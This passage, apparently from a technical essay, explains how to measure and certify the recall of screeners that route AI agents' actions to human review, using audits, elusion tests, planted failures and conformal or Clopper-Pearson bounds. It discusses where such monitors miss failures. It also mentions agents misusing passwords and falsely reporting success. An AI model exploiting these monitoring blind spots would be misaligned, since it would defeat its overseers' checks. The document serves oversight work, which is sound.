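The guarantees are useful where errors are common. The models that Khosravi and Huo tested failed their automatic checks on 5% to 34% of outputs, so the system would usually have to hold some outputs back to meet a limit of 5%. If only 0.1% of outputs were failures, it could meet the same limit without holding any back.

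Research on database searches offers a better model for triage. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) treats recall and precision targets as separate requirements, where precision is the share of returned records that are relevant. When a search has a recall target, the goal is to maximize precision while meeting that target, and a screener should have the same goal.

### End-to-end recall

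Sending a failure to review doesn't stop it if the reviewer approves it. The share of all failures that triage actually stops is

end-to-end recall = screener recall × reviewer detection rate,

where the detection rate is the share of failures sent to review that reviewers recognise. Suppose reviewers recognise 80%. The screener sends 95 of the 100 failures to review, reviewers stop 76 of them and approve the other 19, and end-to-end recall is 76%. Reviewers then let through almost four times as many failures as the screener. Raising the screener's recall from 95% to 99% would bring the total to 79%, while raising the detection rate to 90% would bring it to 85.5%.

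The formula is exact only if the company measures the detection rate on failures that the screener flagged. These failures may be more obvious than the rest, and reviewers could miss more of the failures that only a better screener would flag.

Recall falls with every further stage. *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (Grossman and Cormack, 2021) gives the example of a keyword search that finds 70% of the relevant documents, software that keeps 80% of those, and reviewers who recognise 75% of the relevant documents the software kept. The whole process finds 42%. Grossman and Cormack object to the habit of reporting only the software's 80%.

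Audits of the passed outputs can't detect reviewers' mistakes. *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution*, an article from the e-discovery specialists' association ACEDS, quotes a June 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave in which a search tool reported 100% recall because a sample of the documents it had discarded contained nothing relevant. An expert then checked a random sample of the whole collection, without knowing how the process had classified each document, and estimated recall at 64%. Reviewers had marked the missing documents as irrelevant, and the tool had then trained on those wrong labels. Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* reports that the collection had 45,004 documents and the review team had 24 people, and that a generative AI tool found 88% of the collection's relevant documents.

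The company in the running example should therefore give some outputs that reviewers approved to a second reviewer who doesn't know the first verdict. Of the 3,924 approved outputs, 19 are failures, so a second reviewer who checked 100 a day would find a failure about every two days, if they recognised it. The audits find one every 19 days.

Second reviews will also show how far reviewers agree on what a failure is. Grossman and Cormack estimate that one expert assessing a whole collection would achieve about 65% recall, measured against a second expert's independent judgments. A majority vote of three experts would achieve about 75%. Relevance to a lawsuit is vaguer than most agent failures, so a company can probably do better. But it can't credibly measure 95% recall until its reviewers agree on nearly all clear cases, which requires written rules and a procedure for settling disputes.

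### How software tests differ from AI outputs

Facebook's method worked under conditions that only some AI deployments share. Two deployments that differ in this respect are a coding agent that works on a separate copy of the code and a support agent that emails customers and issues refunds.

A faulty code change often breaks several tests, so Facebook gets several chances to catch it. There are also several chances to catch an agent's harmful plan when it takes many steps and stopping any one of them prevents the harm. For example, the coding agent might search for a password, copy it and then try to use it. A wrong refund is a single action, so the company gets only one chance to catch it. To catch 99.9% of wrong refunds, as Facebook does with faulty changes, the company would have to cut its misses from five a day to one every ten days.

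Facebook's verdicts are also cheap and nearly objective, because a machine can rerun a failing test until the result is clear. The same is true for the coding agent wherever tests cover its work. Some other outputs can also be checked automatically. Khosravi and Huo describe a hospital assistant whose answers are checked against fixed rules on dosage, drug conflicts and citations, and they note that their guarantee covers only harms those rules detect. If such a check is cheap enough to run on every output, the company needs no screener for the failures it covers. Screening is for the remaining failures, where each label requires a review and reviewers may disagree about it.

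A later full check protects Facebook's users from failures the classifier misses. The coding agent's users have the same protection if every test runs before its code goes live, although a bug that no test detects will get through both stages. The support agent's replies get no further check before they reach customers, so five misses a day means customers receive about 1,800 bad replies a year. The company learns of these only from complaints and the occasional audit.

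Engineers can easily withdraw a bad code change before release. A company can make other actions easy to undo by delaying them, for example by holding refunds until the evening or keeping deleted files for a month. The delay has to be longer than the wait for review, or the action will take effect before anyone looks at it. If the harm can't be undone, each miss does its full damage even if an audit finds it the next day, so the company needs higher recall to keep losses at the same level.

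Finally, Facebook's engineers have no reason to write bugs that slip past test selection. The same is true of AI deployments as long as the model stays fixed, developers keep the screener's decisions out of its training, and outsiders can't discover by trial what passes. The hospital assistant doesn't meet these conditions, since its developers update the model every week and train it on the results of the same kind of check that limits its releases. Khosravi and Huo point out that each update changes the confidence scores and the failures together, so a guarantee calibrated before an update doesn't carry over to the updated model. A recall of 95% on last month's failures therefore doesn't guarantee any minimum recall on next month's.

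## Finding the failures among outputs that nobody reviewed

To calculate recall, a company has to count the failures its screener missed, but it never sees them if it reviews only flagged actions. In the running example, reviewers find 95 failures a day, and the screener flagged all of them, so recall among the reviewed actions is 100%. It would still be 100% if the screener caught only ten failures a day.

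### Selective labels

*The Selective Labels Problem* (2017) describes this difficulty in bail decisions. A court learns whether a defendant returns for trial only if the judge releases them, so the defendants with known outcomes are not a random sample. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2017), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues used data on 758,027 people arrested in New York City. Their model could score every defendant, but they had outcomes only for those who were released.

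They partly got around this because New York's courts assign cases to judges more or less at random. Lenient judges release some defendants whom stricter judges would have jailed, which shows what those defendants do after release. A screener with one fixed threshold has no such variation in strictness, so the company has to create it by reviewing some of the passed actions at random.

Selective labels also affect training. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, point out that a model trained on such data estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1) instead of P(*Y* | *X*). In triage, *Y* is whether an action fails, *X* is its features and *D* = 1 means that somebody reviewed it. Suppose the agents start sending invoices in the wrong currency and the screener gives these actions low scores. No reviewer sees them, so the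 training data contain no examples, and the retrained screener will probably score them low again. If the company labels every passed action harmless, it trains the screener to pass invoices in the wrong currency.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied calls to a child-abuse hotline, where the county learns outcomes only for the calls it investigates. In a version with partly artificial labels, a model trained on investigated calls did badly on the calls that staff would confidently have dismissed, and testing it on investigated calls didn't reveal the problem. As a remedy, they treated the staff's confident dismissals as correct labels. That won't work for measuring a screener's recall, because it would mean assuming that the actions the screener most confidently passes are harmless.

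### Verification bias in medical tests

Medical researchers call a closely related problem *verification bias*. Doctors usually order a biopsy only after an abnormal scan, so they rarely find out which patients with normal scans are ill. Begg and Greenes showed in 1983 that leaving out the unverified patients can seriously bias a test's measured accuracy, and that correcting the bias requires assumptions about how doctors chose whom to verify.

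Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example with 500 patients:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Ill among those biopsied |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, a sensitivity (the medical term for recall) of 91%. But doctors biopsied three quarters of the patients with abnormal scans and a tenth of those with normal scans. Scaling each group's count up to all its patients gives about 67 cases with abnormal scans and 50 with normal ones, so the corrected sensitivity is 57%.

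The correction depends heavily on the number of missed cases found. The corrected sensitivity would be 63% with four missed cases instead of five, 87% with one, and 100% with none. Cronin and Vickers also discuss a published study that reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% for a cervical cancer test. One missed case would have reduced that to 70%.

Researchers often overlook verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review of 145 studies from 1976 to 1980, in which 26% had this bias and their authors hadn't recognised it.

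### Reviewing a random sample before launch

The most direct remedy is to review a random sample of actions before the screener decides anything. The company then runs the screener on the same actions and counts how many of the failures the screener would have flagged. Facebook does this continuously in its learning test runs, where machines do the checking instead of reviewers.

When failures are rare, the sample has to be very large. *Heuristic Stopping Rules For Technology-Assisted Review* (Yang, Lewis and Frieder, 2021) calculates that estimating recall to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, requires a sample with about 385 relevant documents. If 1% of documents are relevant, that means reviewing about 38,500. At the running example's prevalence of 0.1%, it would mean about 385,000 reviews, or 77 days of the company's full capacity. The figure of 385 is for a recall of 50%,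 the worst case, and a screener with high recall needs fewer.

A cheaper plan would use all 5,000 daily reviews for 20 days and find about 100 failures. The company must keep some of these out of the screener's training data, since a screener tends to do better on failures it was trained on.

Even this sample would probably miss the rarest failures. A kind of failure that occurs once a month has about a 3% chance of appearing in it. The sample also can't include failures that begin after launch, for example when the company gives its agents a new tool.

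### Audits and the weighted recall estimate

After launch, the company can keep looking for misses by auditing passed actions. To estimate recall, it weights each failure it finds by the inverse of the probability that it would have reviewed that action:

estimated recall = Σ 1/π over flagged failures / Σ 1/π over all failures found,

where π is the probability of review. Flagged actions always go to review, so π is 1 and each flagged failure counts once. With 1,000 audits among 96,000 passed actions, π is 1/96, so each miss found in an audit stands for 96 misses. Begg and Greenes's correction, as Cronin and Vickers present it, works the same way.

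The estimate is almost useless for a single day. The true recall is 95% each day, but the audits find one of the five misses only about once every 19 days. On a typical day they find none, and the estimated recall is 95/95, or 100%. On a day when they find one, it is 95/(95 + 96), or about 50%.

Pooling 30 days of results helps. The screener flags 2,850 failures in that time and misses 150, and the audits could produce any of these estimates:

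| Misses found in 30 days of audits | Probability | Estimated recall |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 21% | 100% |
| 1 | 33% | 96.7% |
| 2 | 26% | 93.7% |
| 3 | 13% | 90.8% |
| 4 or more | 7% | 88.1% or less |

After a year, the audits will have found about 19 misses, and the standard error of the estimate will be about 1.1 percentage points. The usual confidence intervals can be misleading when the audits find only a few misses. In one of Cronin and Vickers's simulations, which verified 10% of patients, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 77% of the time. They were measuring how well a test ranks patients, but the intervals were unreliable for the same reason, a scarcity of missed cases.

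Audits are also slow to find new problems. If a new kind of failure occurs once a day and always gets past the screener, audits will take 96 days on average to catch one. And they use up reviews that could have gone to the next-highest-scoring actions, which may include some of the failures the screener missed.

The weights are correct only if the company knows each action's probability of review. It should use a random number generator to choose which actions to audit, and record the probabilities at the time. If reviewers instead pick actions that look suspicious to them, the probabilities are unknown, and so are the correct weights. De-Arteaga and colleagues stress that the weighting also requires every case to have some chance of getting a label. If the company never audits a certain type of action, weighting can't correct for the missing labels.

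### Auditing by score

The company can often find more misses with the same 1,000 audits by concentrating on actions that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 16,000 of the passed actions scored just below it and 80,000 scored lower. A miss with probability π of being audited adds 1/π − 1 to the variance of the estimated daily number of misses. If the company audits passed actions at a uniform rate of 1 in 96, each of the five misses adds 95, for a total of 475.

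Suppose it does 500 audits in each band, so that π is 1/32 in the upper band and 1/160 in the lower one. The variance falls to 4 × 31 + 159 = 283 if four of the five misses are in the upper band, and rises to 31 + 4 × 159 = 667 if four are in the lower band.

The table compares three ways of dividing the audits. The standard errors are for recall estimated over a year, in percentage points.

| Audits in upper / lower band | Four misses in upper band: days per miss found | Standard error | Four misses in lower band: days per miss found | Standard error |
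|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 167 / 833 (equal rates) | 19 | 1.1 | 19 | 1.1 |
| 500 / 500 | 8 | 0.8 | 18 | 1.3 |
| 800 / 200 | 5 | 1.1 | 17 | 2.0 |

If most misses are in the upper band, the company finds misses almost four times as often with 800 audits there as with equal audit rates in both bands, but its recall estimate is no more precise. The one miss in the lower band now has a weight of 400, and the uncertainty about it cancels the precision gained from the extra audits in the upper band. The best way to allocate audits therefore depends on whether the company wants to collect training examples or estimate recall.

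The same allocation works badly if four of the five misses have low scores. In 74% of 30-day periods, the audits would find nothing in the lower band, and the estimated recall would be about 99% on average. Most misses could easily have low scores, because a screener may give very low scores to failures unlike any it has trained on. A company that doesn't know where its misses are should start with equal rates and move audits towards the threshold only gradually, keeping a substantial share in the lower band.

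### Reverts, complaints and incident reports

The screening team can learn of some misses without an audit. Engineers *revert* faulty code changes (withdraw them after they have been added to the shared code), and customers complain about wrong refunds. These signals take the team almost no work to collect and can come from any of the 96,000 passed actions.

Signals such as complaints and reverts reveal only failures that somebody notices and reports. A customer who receives a refund they weren't entitled to is unlikely to complain. Some signals also take months to arrive, so the latest month will look better than it was. And a revert doesn't prove that the change was bad, since engineers also revert sound changes when plans shift.

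The company can't include these misses in the weighted estimate, because it doesn't know the probability that a miss leads to a report. It can use them to set an upper limit on recall. If complaints over 30 days reveal 40 confirmed misses, recall was at most 2,850/2,890, or 98.6%. The company can then use audits to estimate roughly how many misses went unreported. If a quarter of the misses found in audits also led to a complaint, the true number of misses is probably about four times the number reported. This check is crude because audits find only 19 misses a year.

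It would be a mistake to count a passed action as harmless just because nobody complained about it. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* warns about the equivalent mistake in medicine. When researchers give patients who test positive a better follow-up test than patients who test negative, the original test looks more accurate than it is.

### The elusion test

Lawyers have the most experience with sampling discarded items. Their elusion test, introduced earlier, samples the *null set*, the documents that a search left out.

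In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found such a test reasonable and proportionate for a keyword search. The court reasoned that any search will miss some relevant documents, and that a party can estimate how many by sampling the null set. The plaintiffs had proposed a margin of error of 2% at 95% confidence, which requires a sample of about 2,400 documents.

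That margin is far too wide when failures are rare. In the running example, 2% of the passed actions is 1,920, but the whole day's output contains only 100 failures. ACEDS's *There Is No One-Size-Fits-All Sample Size Appropriate for TAR Validation* recommends elusion tests partly because estimating recall takes so many reviews when relevant documents are rare. Elusion tests do need fewer reviews, but when relevant documents are rare, elusion, like the residual failure rate, is low no matter how poor the recall is.

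A company can estimate recall from elusion by multiplying the elusion rate by the number of unreviewed documents, which gives the estimated number of misses. This assumes that reviewers judged every document they saw correctly. ACEDS gives a hypothetical case in which reviewers marked 250,000 documents as relevant and rejected 750,000, while 4 million went unreviewed. An elusion rate of 2% implies 80,000 missed documents and a recall of 76%. But if 10% of the documents marked relevant were actually irrelevant, and 40% of the rejected documents were actually relevant, the review found only 225,000 of 605,000 relevant documents, a recall of 37%.

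O'Halloran, McManus and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology-Assisted Review*, measured the difference in a real Irish lawsuit. Experienced barristers searched 169,000 documents on several topics. For six topics, the team compared the elusion test with a blind check, in which an independent reviewer judged samples of both reviewed and unreviewed documents without knowing the earlier verdicts. The independent reviewer also rechecked the elusion samples. These are the recall estimates for a commercial search tool:

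| Topic | Elusion test, original reviewer | Same sample, independent reviewer | Blind check of all groups |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94% | 94% | 65% |
| 3 | 89% | 98% | 69% |
| 4 | 40% | 54% | 54% |
| 5 | 40% | 32% | 24% |
| 7 | 67% | 93% | 42% |
| 9 | 91% | 40% | 55% |

The original reviewers' elusion tests overstated recall on five topics, by 16 to 36 percentage points, and understated it on topic 4. O'Halloran and colleagues suggest that reviewers can be biased because they know the sample isn't supposed to contain relevant documents. Using an independent reviewer didn't reliably fix the test. On topic 9 the estimate fell from 91% to 40%, but on topic 7 it rose from 67% to 93%, further from the blind check's result.

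The team included Grossman and Cormack, who developed the rival tool that performed better, so they had an interest in the result. The blind check also relied on one person's judgment. Still, the Redgrave study described earlier supports the same conclusion.

Grossman was also the special master, a court-appointed expert, in the case that produced the best-known alternative. The order in *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* (Gilbert, 2018) required parties using such software to sample 500 documents marked relevant, 500 that reviewers had rejected and 2,000 that the software had excluded. A lawyer who knows the case judges all 3,000 in one mixed set, without knowing which group each came from. Under the order, a recall of 70% to 80% is consistent with an adequate review, but the parties must also consider how important the missed documents are and how much new information they contain.

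Courts have since taken different positions. An ACEDS article reports that judges in the *Uber* and *Insulin Pricing* cases rejected validation by elusion sample alone and required the three-part method. Its author advised the plaintiffs' lawyers in both cases. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI* (2024), according to the law firm Sidley, the parties disagreed over whether to measure recall or elusion, and the judge ordered them to disclose end-to-end recall. But Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) reports that a judge refused in June 2026 to make LinkedIn disclose elusion estimates, because the plaintiffs hadn't identified a specific deficiency in its documents. None of these rulings establishes that a low elusion rate proves high recall.

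### Reviewers who overlook failures or disagree

Facebook could rerun a flaky test until it had a reliable result, but a company that relies on human verdicts has to allow for two kinds of error, which affect the recall estimate very differently.

Failures that reviewers overlook may not bias the recall estimate. At the 80% detection rate used earlier, reviewers find 76 of the 95 flagged failures, and the audits imply about four misses a day instead of five. The estimate is still 95%, or 76/(76 + 4), because both counts fall by the same proportion. It therefore can't show that end-to-end recall is lower.

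The undercounts no longer cancel out if reviewers are less attentive during audits. If they recognise 80% of flagged failures but only 40% of audited ones, the estimate rises to 76/(76 + 2), or 97%. The company can reduce this bias by mixing audited outputs into the ordinary queue so that reviewers can't tell them from flagged ones.

False alarms do much more damage. Suppose reviewers wrongly call one harmless action in 1,000 a failure. They will make about one such mistake a day in the audits, and with its weight of 96, it adds far more to the estimate than the real misses do. A second reviewer can help, depending on how the company combines the verdicts. If the two reviewers make independent errors at these rates, the results are:

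| What counts as a failure | Failures recognised | False alarms | Estimated recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer says so | 80% | 0.1% | 44% |
| Either of two says so | 96% | 0.2% | 33% |
| Both say so | 64% | 0.0001% | 95% |

Counting only the failures that both reviewers agree on gives the best estimate. It leaves out more than a third of the real failures, but it leaves out the same share from flagged actions as from passed ones. A company that wants to prevent harm should still stop an action if either reviewer objects. To save effort, it can ask for a second opinion only on actions that the first reviewer called failures, provided it does this for both flagged and audited actions. If it double-checks only the audited actions, the estimate is too high again.

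Real reviewers' errors are unlikely to be independent, because some failures are hard for everyone to recognise. If both reviewers overlook subtle failures and the screener tends to pass them too, the recall estimate will be too high under any of these rules.

Even expert verdicts can change. Cameron reports that the expert in the Redgrave study first marked 73 of 1,000 documents as relevant, then changed ten more to relevant after the researchers showed him an AI tool's reasoning on documents he had rejected. Unless the tool persuaded him wrongly, his first review missed at least 12% of the documents he eventually considered relevant. Cameron notes that no second expert checked whether the changes were correct, and that nobody challenged the expert's positive verdicts in the same way. A second reviewer should therefore give a verdict before seeing an AI system's explanation or the first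 reviewer's decision.

### Synthetic and planted failures

A company can test the screener without waiting for rare failures by writing artificial ones or altering records of real actions so that they contain a failure. The labels are known in advance, so the test needs no review. If the screener catches 95 of 100 planted failures, the standard error of the estimated recall is 2.2 percentage points. Audits would take about three months to reach that precision.

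But this measures recall on planted failures. If the screener misses only the five unrelated mistakes in the earlier breakdown by cause, its measured recall will be 100% on a test set of misused passwords and wrong discounts. The company can plant many kinds of failure and weight each by its real frequency, but it needs audits to learn those frequencies, and it can't plant a kind nobody has thought of.

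The result can also depend on small details, since Mohammadi's model reliably caught only one of the four invented promises. Altered records may be easier to detect than real failures because editing can leave traces, such as a timestamp out of order. If planted examples enter the training data, the screener may learn to recognise those traces.

Planted failures are more useful for checking the reviewers and the measurement method. De-Arteaga and colleagues used artificial labels to create a blind spot, then checked which evaluation could detect it. A company could similarly leave one known kind of failure out of the classifier's training data and check whether its audits detect the resulting misses.

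The company can also add planted failures, which have no real effect, to the review queue and count how many the reviewers recognise. If they recognise 80% of those among flagged actions and 40% of those among audits, the company can divide the number of real failures found in each group by that group's rate, which corrects the recall estimate from 97% to 95%. If the planted failures in the audits are easier to recognise than the real ones, the correction will be too small and the recall estimate will stay too high.

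## Choosing the threshold and certifying the recall

To choose a threshold with a known recall, the company needs the screener's scores for a sample of confirmed failures. These failures should come from reviewing a random sample of all actions, flagged or not, and the screener must not have been trained on them.

### The empirical quantile

Suppose the company has 100 such failures and wants a recall of 95%. The obvious method is to sort the failures by score and set the threshold at the sixth-lowest score. Five failures then score below the threshold and 95 score at or above it. Statisticians call this kind of cutoff an *empirical quantile*.

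The threshold tends to have slightly lower recall on new failures than on the sample used to choose it. Over many samples of 100 failures, the average recall is 94.1%, and 62% of samples lead to a threshold whose true recall is below the 95% target. A larger sample makes the shortfalls smaller, but the threshold still misses its target about half the time because the recall estimate is about as likely to be too high as too low.

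Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, showed this with 1,000 simulated data sets. In each data set, they picked the threshold that just kept the measured error rate on one class below 5%. Only about half of these thresholds kept the true error rate below 5%. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

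### The conformal correction

Conformal prediction is a family of methods that turn a model's scores into guarantees without assumptions about the model. For a target recall *r* and *n* calibration failures, the conformal threshold is the *k*-th lowest score, where

*k* = (1 − *r*) × (*n* + 1), rounded down.

If nothing distinguishes a new failure from the *n* old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 ranks. The screener misses it only if it ranks among the lowest *k*, which has probability *k*/(*n* + 1), at most 1 − *r*. With 100 old failures and a target of 95%, *k* is 5, so the threshold moves down from the sixth-lowest score to the fifth-lowest. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the same correction as raising the share of failures to catch in the sample from *r* to *r* × (1 + 1/*n*), here from 95%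 to 95.95%.

This assumes *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the old and new failures is equally likely. The calculation doesn't use harmless actions. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) showed that a conformal method can calibrate on one class alone and guarantee the error rate for that class, so the result doesn't depend on how common failures are.

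The conformal guarantee averages over calibration samples as well as new failures, but the company draws one sample, sets one threshold and may use it for months. With 100 failures in the calibration sample, 44% of samples give a threshold with a true recall below 95%, and 9% give one below 92%. The company can't tell whether its own sample is one of those with low recall.

### A bound that holds for most calibration samples

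For a certificate, the company needs a method that rarely produces a bad threshold. The Clopper-Pearson bound does this with the binomial distribution. If the screener misses *m* of *n* failures, the lower bound on recall at confidence 1 − δ is the value *L* that solves

P(Bin(*n*, 1 − *L*) ≤ *m*) = δ,

where Bin(*n*, 1 − *L*) is the number of misses among *n* independent failures when the true recall is *L*. At 95% confidence, δ is 5%. *L* is then the recall at which so few misses would have only a 5% chance of occurring.

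The company chooses the highest threshold for which *L* is at least 95%. With 100 failures, it can miss one, which gives an *L* of 95.3%. The threshold is therefore the second-lowest score among the failures. The company can use the same 100 failures both to set the threshold and to certify the recall, because the rule fixes the rank before anyone looks at the scores. Tong and colleagues proved that the guarantee holds for any scoring method.

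The three methods give these results for 100 calibration failures and a target recall of 95%:

| Method | Threshold | Sample failures caught | Average true recall | Chance that true recall is below 95% |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Empirical quantile | 6th-lowest score | 95 | 94.1% | 62% |
| Conformal | 5th-lowest score | 96 | 95.0% | 44% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 2nd-lowest score | 99 | 98.0% | 4% |

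The conformal threshold also guarantees a recall with high confidence, but a lower one. If the threshold is the fifth-lowest of 100 calibration scores, recall is at least about 91% with 95% confidence, by Vovk's formula for a single calibration sample.

The Clopper-Pearson bound assumes that the failures are independent draws from one distribution. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, points out that exchangeability without independence isn't enough for such a high-confidence bound. The company would break the assumption by collecting all its failures on one day. In the earlier breakdown by cause, 70 of the day's 100 failures came from two leaked passwords, so a screener that recognised those two incidents would get credit for 70 catches. Such a sample is good evidence only about that day, because different passwords will leak next month. Collecting one failure a day for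 100 days would be much better, because most would have different causes.

A certificate doesn't limit the selection rate either. Lowering the threshold from the sixth-lowest to the second-lowest score sends more actions to review, and the company may not have enough reviewers. Gao found the equivalent problem, with the classes reversed, in monitors that use a language model's internal activations to predict unsafe behaviour by an agent. One monitor ranked attempts well, scoring a random unsafe attempt above a random safe one 92% of the time. But at the threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5% of cases, it detected none of the 38 cases that contained an unsafe attempt.

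### Conformal risk control

The methods so far treat every miss alike. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extend the conformal correction to losses of different sizes, such as the cost of a missed failure. The company chooses the highest threshold for which

*n*/(*n* + 1) × average loss in the sample + *B*/(*n* + 1) ≤ α,

where *B* is the largest possible loss from one failure and α is the limit. If the failures are exchangeable, the expected loss from a new failure is then at most α. With a loss of 1 for every miss and 0 for every catch, this gives exactly the conformal threshold.

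The second term adds one imaginary failure with the worst possible loss, and it can be large when harm is very uneven. If the worst failure costs $10,000 and there are 100 calibration failures, the second term is $99, so the company can't guarantee an expected loss below $99 per failure unless it reviews everything. In the earlier example, where 95 failures cost $100 each and five cost $10,000 each, the average cost is $595, and $99 is a sixth of that.

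The guarantee again applies to the average over calibration samples. Angelopoulos and colleagues tested it on software that marks polyps in medical images, with a 10% limit on the share of each polyp's pixels that the software misses. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average share missed was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. The average was within the limit, but many individual splits must have exceeded it.

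The method also requires that the loss never rise as the threshold falls. Missed failures satisfy this condition, but the share of false positives among flagged actions doesn't. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) gives guarantees without the condition when the calibration sample is large compared with the number of candidate thresholds.

If the company calibrates on sessions and defines the loss as the share of each session's failures that the screener misses, the limit applies to the average of that share across sessions. This average can differ a lot from the share of all failures missed, as in the earlier breakdown by cause.

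### Learn then Test

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice of threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. For each candidate threshold, the company tests the hypothesis that its recall is too low. With *m* misses among *n* independent failures, the *p*-value is

*p* = P(Bin(*n*, 1 − *r*) ≤ *m*),

and the company keeps the thresholds whose *p*-values are low enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold it keeps has a recall of at least *r*. It can then choose among them freely, for example by picking the one that sends the fewest actions to review, even if it uses the same data to compare them.

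How low the *p*-value must be depends on how the company corrects for testing many thresholds. The simplest correction, Bonferroni, divides δ by the number of candidates. With 100 candidates and δ at 5%, each *p*-value must be at most 0.0005. A sample of 100 failures is too small to certify 95% recall at that level, because even with no misses the *p*-value is 0.006.

*Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this problem. The company starts with the lowest threshold, which sends nearly everything to review, and raises it step by step until a test fails. Every test can use the full 5%, as long as the company fixes the order in advance and stops at the first failure. For a single threshold and simple misses, this gives the same result as the Clopper-Pearson rule, apart from differences due to the spacing of the candidate thresholds.

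Learn then Test is more useful when a system has several thresholds or must meet several limits at once. *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing* (2022) applies it to combinations of thresholds. It also works for losses between 0 and 1, where the exact binomial formula no longer applies. For these, Angelopoulos and colleagues use the Hoeffding-Bentkus *p*-value,

*p* = min{exp(−*n* × *h*(min(*R*, α), α)), *e* × P(Bin(*n*, α) ≤ ⌈*nR*⌉)},

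where *R* is the average loss in the sample and *h*(*a*, *b*) = *a* ln(*a*/*b*) + (1 − *a*) ln((1 − *a*)/(1 − *b*)). For simple misses the exact formula is better. With one miss in 100 failures and a target of 95%, the exact *p*-value is 0.037, which passes, and the Hoeffding-Bentkus value is 0.084, which doesn't.

The choice of bound can matter a lot in practice. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tried three bounds on the error rate among the outputs that a system released, scanning the thresholds in a fixed sequence for 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and error limit. At strict limits, the simplest bound certified 51 combinations, one that accounts for variance certified 72, and one based on sequential betting certified 80. Most combinations failed because the models made far more errors than the limit allowed, which no choice of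 bound can fix.

### How many failures a certificate needs

The smallest possible sample is one in which the screener misses nothing. If the true recall is *r*, it catches all of *n* independent failures with probability *r*^*n*. For 95% confidence, this must be at most 5%, so

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(*r*).

For high recall this is roughly 3/(1 − *r*). Tong and colleagues and Gao derive the same minimum for the classes they protect.

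In the running example, reviewing 1,000 actions drawn at random from all 100,000 finds about one failure a day. The company's ordinary audits don't provide such a sample because they cover only passed actions. The last column shows the time needed if the company used its whole review capacity, as it could before launch.

| Recall to certify | Failures needed, with no misses | At 1,000 random reviews a day | At 5,000 random reviews a day |
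|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 95% | 59 | 2 months | 12 days |
| 99% | 299 | 10 months | 2 months |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | 8 years | 20 months |

A better screener doesn't reduce these numbers. A company with 59 failures can't certify 99% recall even if its screener is perfect. Over eight years the agents, the screener and the failures would all change, so in practice the company can't certify 99.9% recall.

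The same limit applies to certified false alarm rates. In one of Gao's tests, the calibration data contained only 23 independent safe cases. Certifying a false alarm rate of 10% requires 29, so the procedure did not set a threshold.

A test that allows no misses is the cheapest, but good screeners often fail it. The company can collect more failures and allow a few misses:

| Misses allowed | Failures needed to certify 95% | Chance of passing if true recall is 98% | Chance of passing if true recall is 99% |
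|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 59 | 30% | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% | 87% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% | 98% |

The company has to choose the row before it sees the results. If it starts with 59 failures, finds a miss and carries on to 93, it gives itself a second chance to pass, and the confidence falls below 95%.

The screener in the running example, with a true recall of exactly 95%, will almost never get a certificate of 95%. If it misses five of 100 failures, as expected, the lower bound on its recall is about 90%. Operators should also use the lower bound when relying on published figures. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes a cheap detector for runs in which an agent wrongly reports success. The detector catches 72% of these runs when it flags 10% of all runs. The 95% confidence interval runs from 63% to 80%, so a cautious operator should plan for 63%.

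### Separate data for tuning and certifying

Before a company certifies a screener, it usually tries many versions with different features, models and thresholds. If it picks the version that did best on a set of failures and then certifies it on the same failures, the certified recall is too high, because part of that version's success was luck.

Suppose the company tries 20 versions, all with a true recall of 94%, and tests each on the same 59 failures. Each version has a 2.6% chance of catching all 59. If the versions' misses were independent, the chance that at least one of the 20 would pass would be 41%. Real versions resemble each other, so the actual chance would be lower, but still above the 5% that the company believes it is risking.

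The simplest remedy is to split the confirmed failures into three groups. The company trains the screener on the first, compares versions and thresholds on the second, then freezes the system and tests it once on the third. The Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for that final test however many versions the company tried before. With Learn then Test, the company can choose a candidate and certify it on the same data, but only from candidates it listed in advance and included in the correction.

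Splitting the failures between tuning and certification means waiting longer to collect enough of them, which is a problem when only one arrives a day. The company can save some effort by reusing old certification failures to test a new screener, as long as it didn't use them to train or select that screener. If it keeps reusing them and drops every screener that fails, they gradually become tuning data, and it has to collect new failures for certification.

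### Why the recalls of several stages do not simply multiply

Some triage systems have several stages. A classifier that uses very little compute might release most actions, and a better one might then release some of the rest. A failure reaches review only if both stages hold it. If each stage holds 98% of all failures, the system's recall is 98% when both miss the same failures and 96% when they miss entirely different ones. Multiplying the two rates gives 96.04%, which is correct only if the stages miss failures independently.

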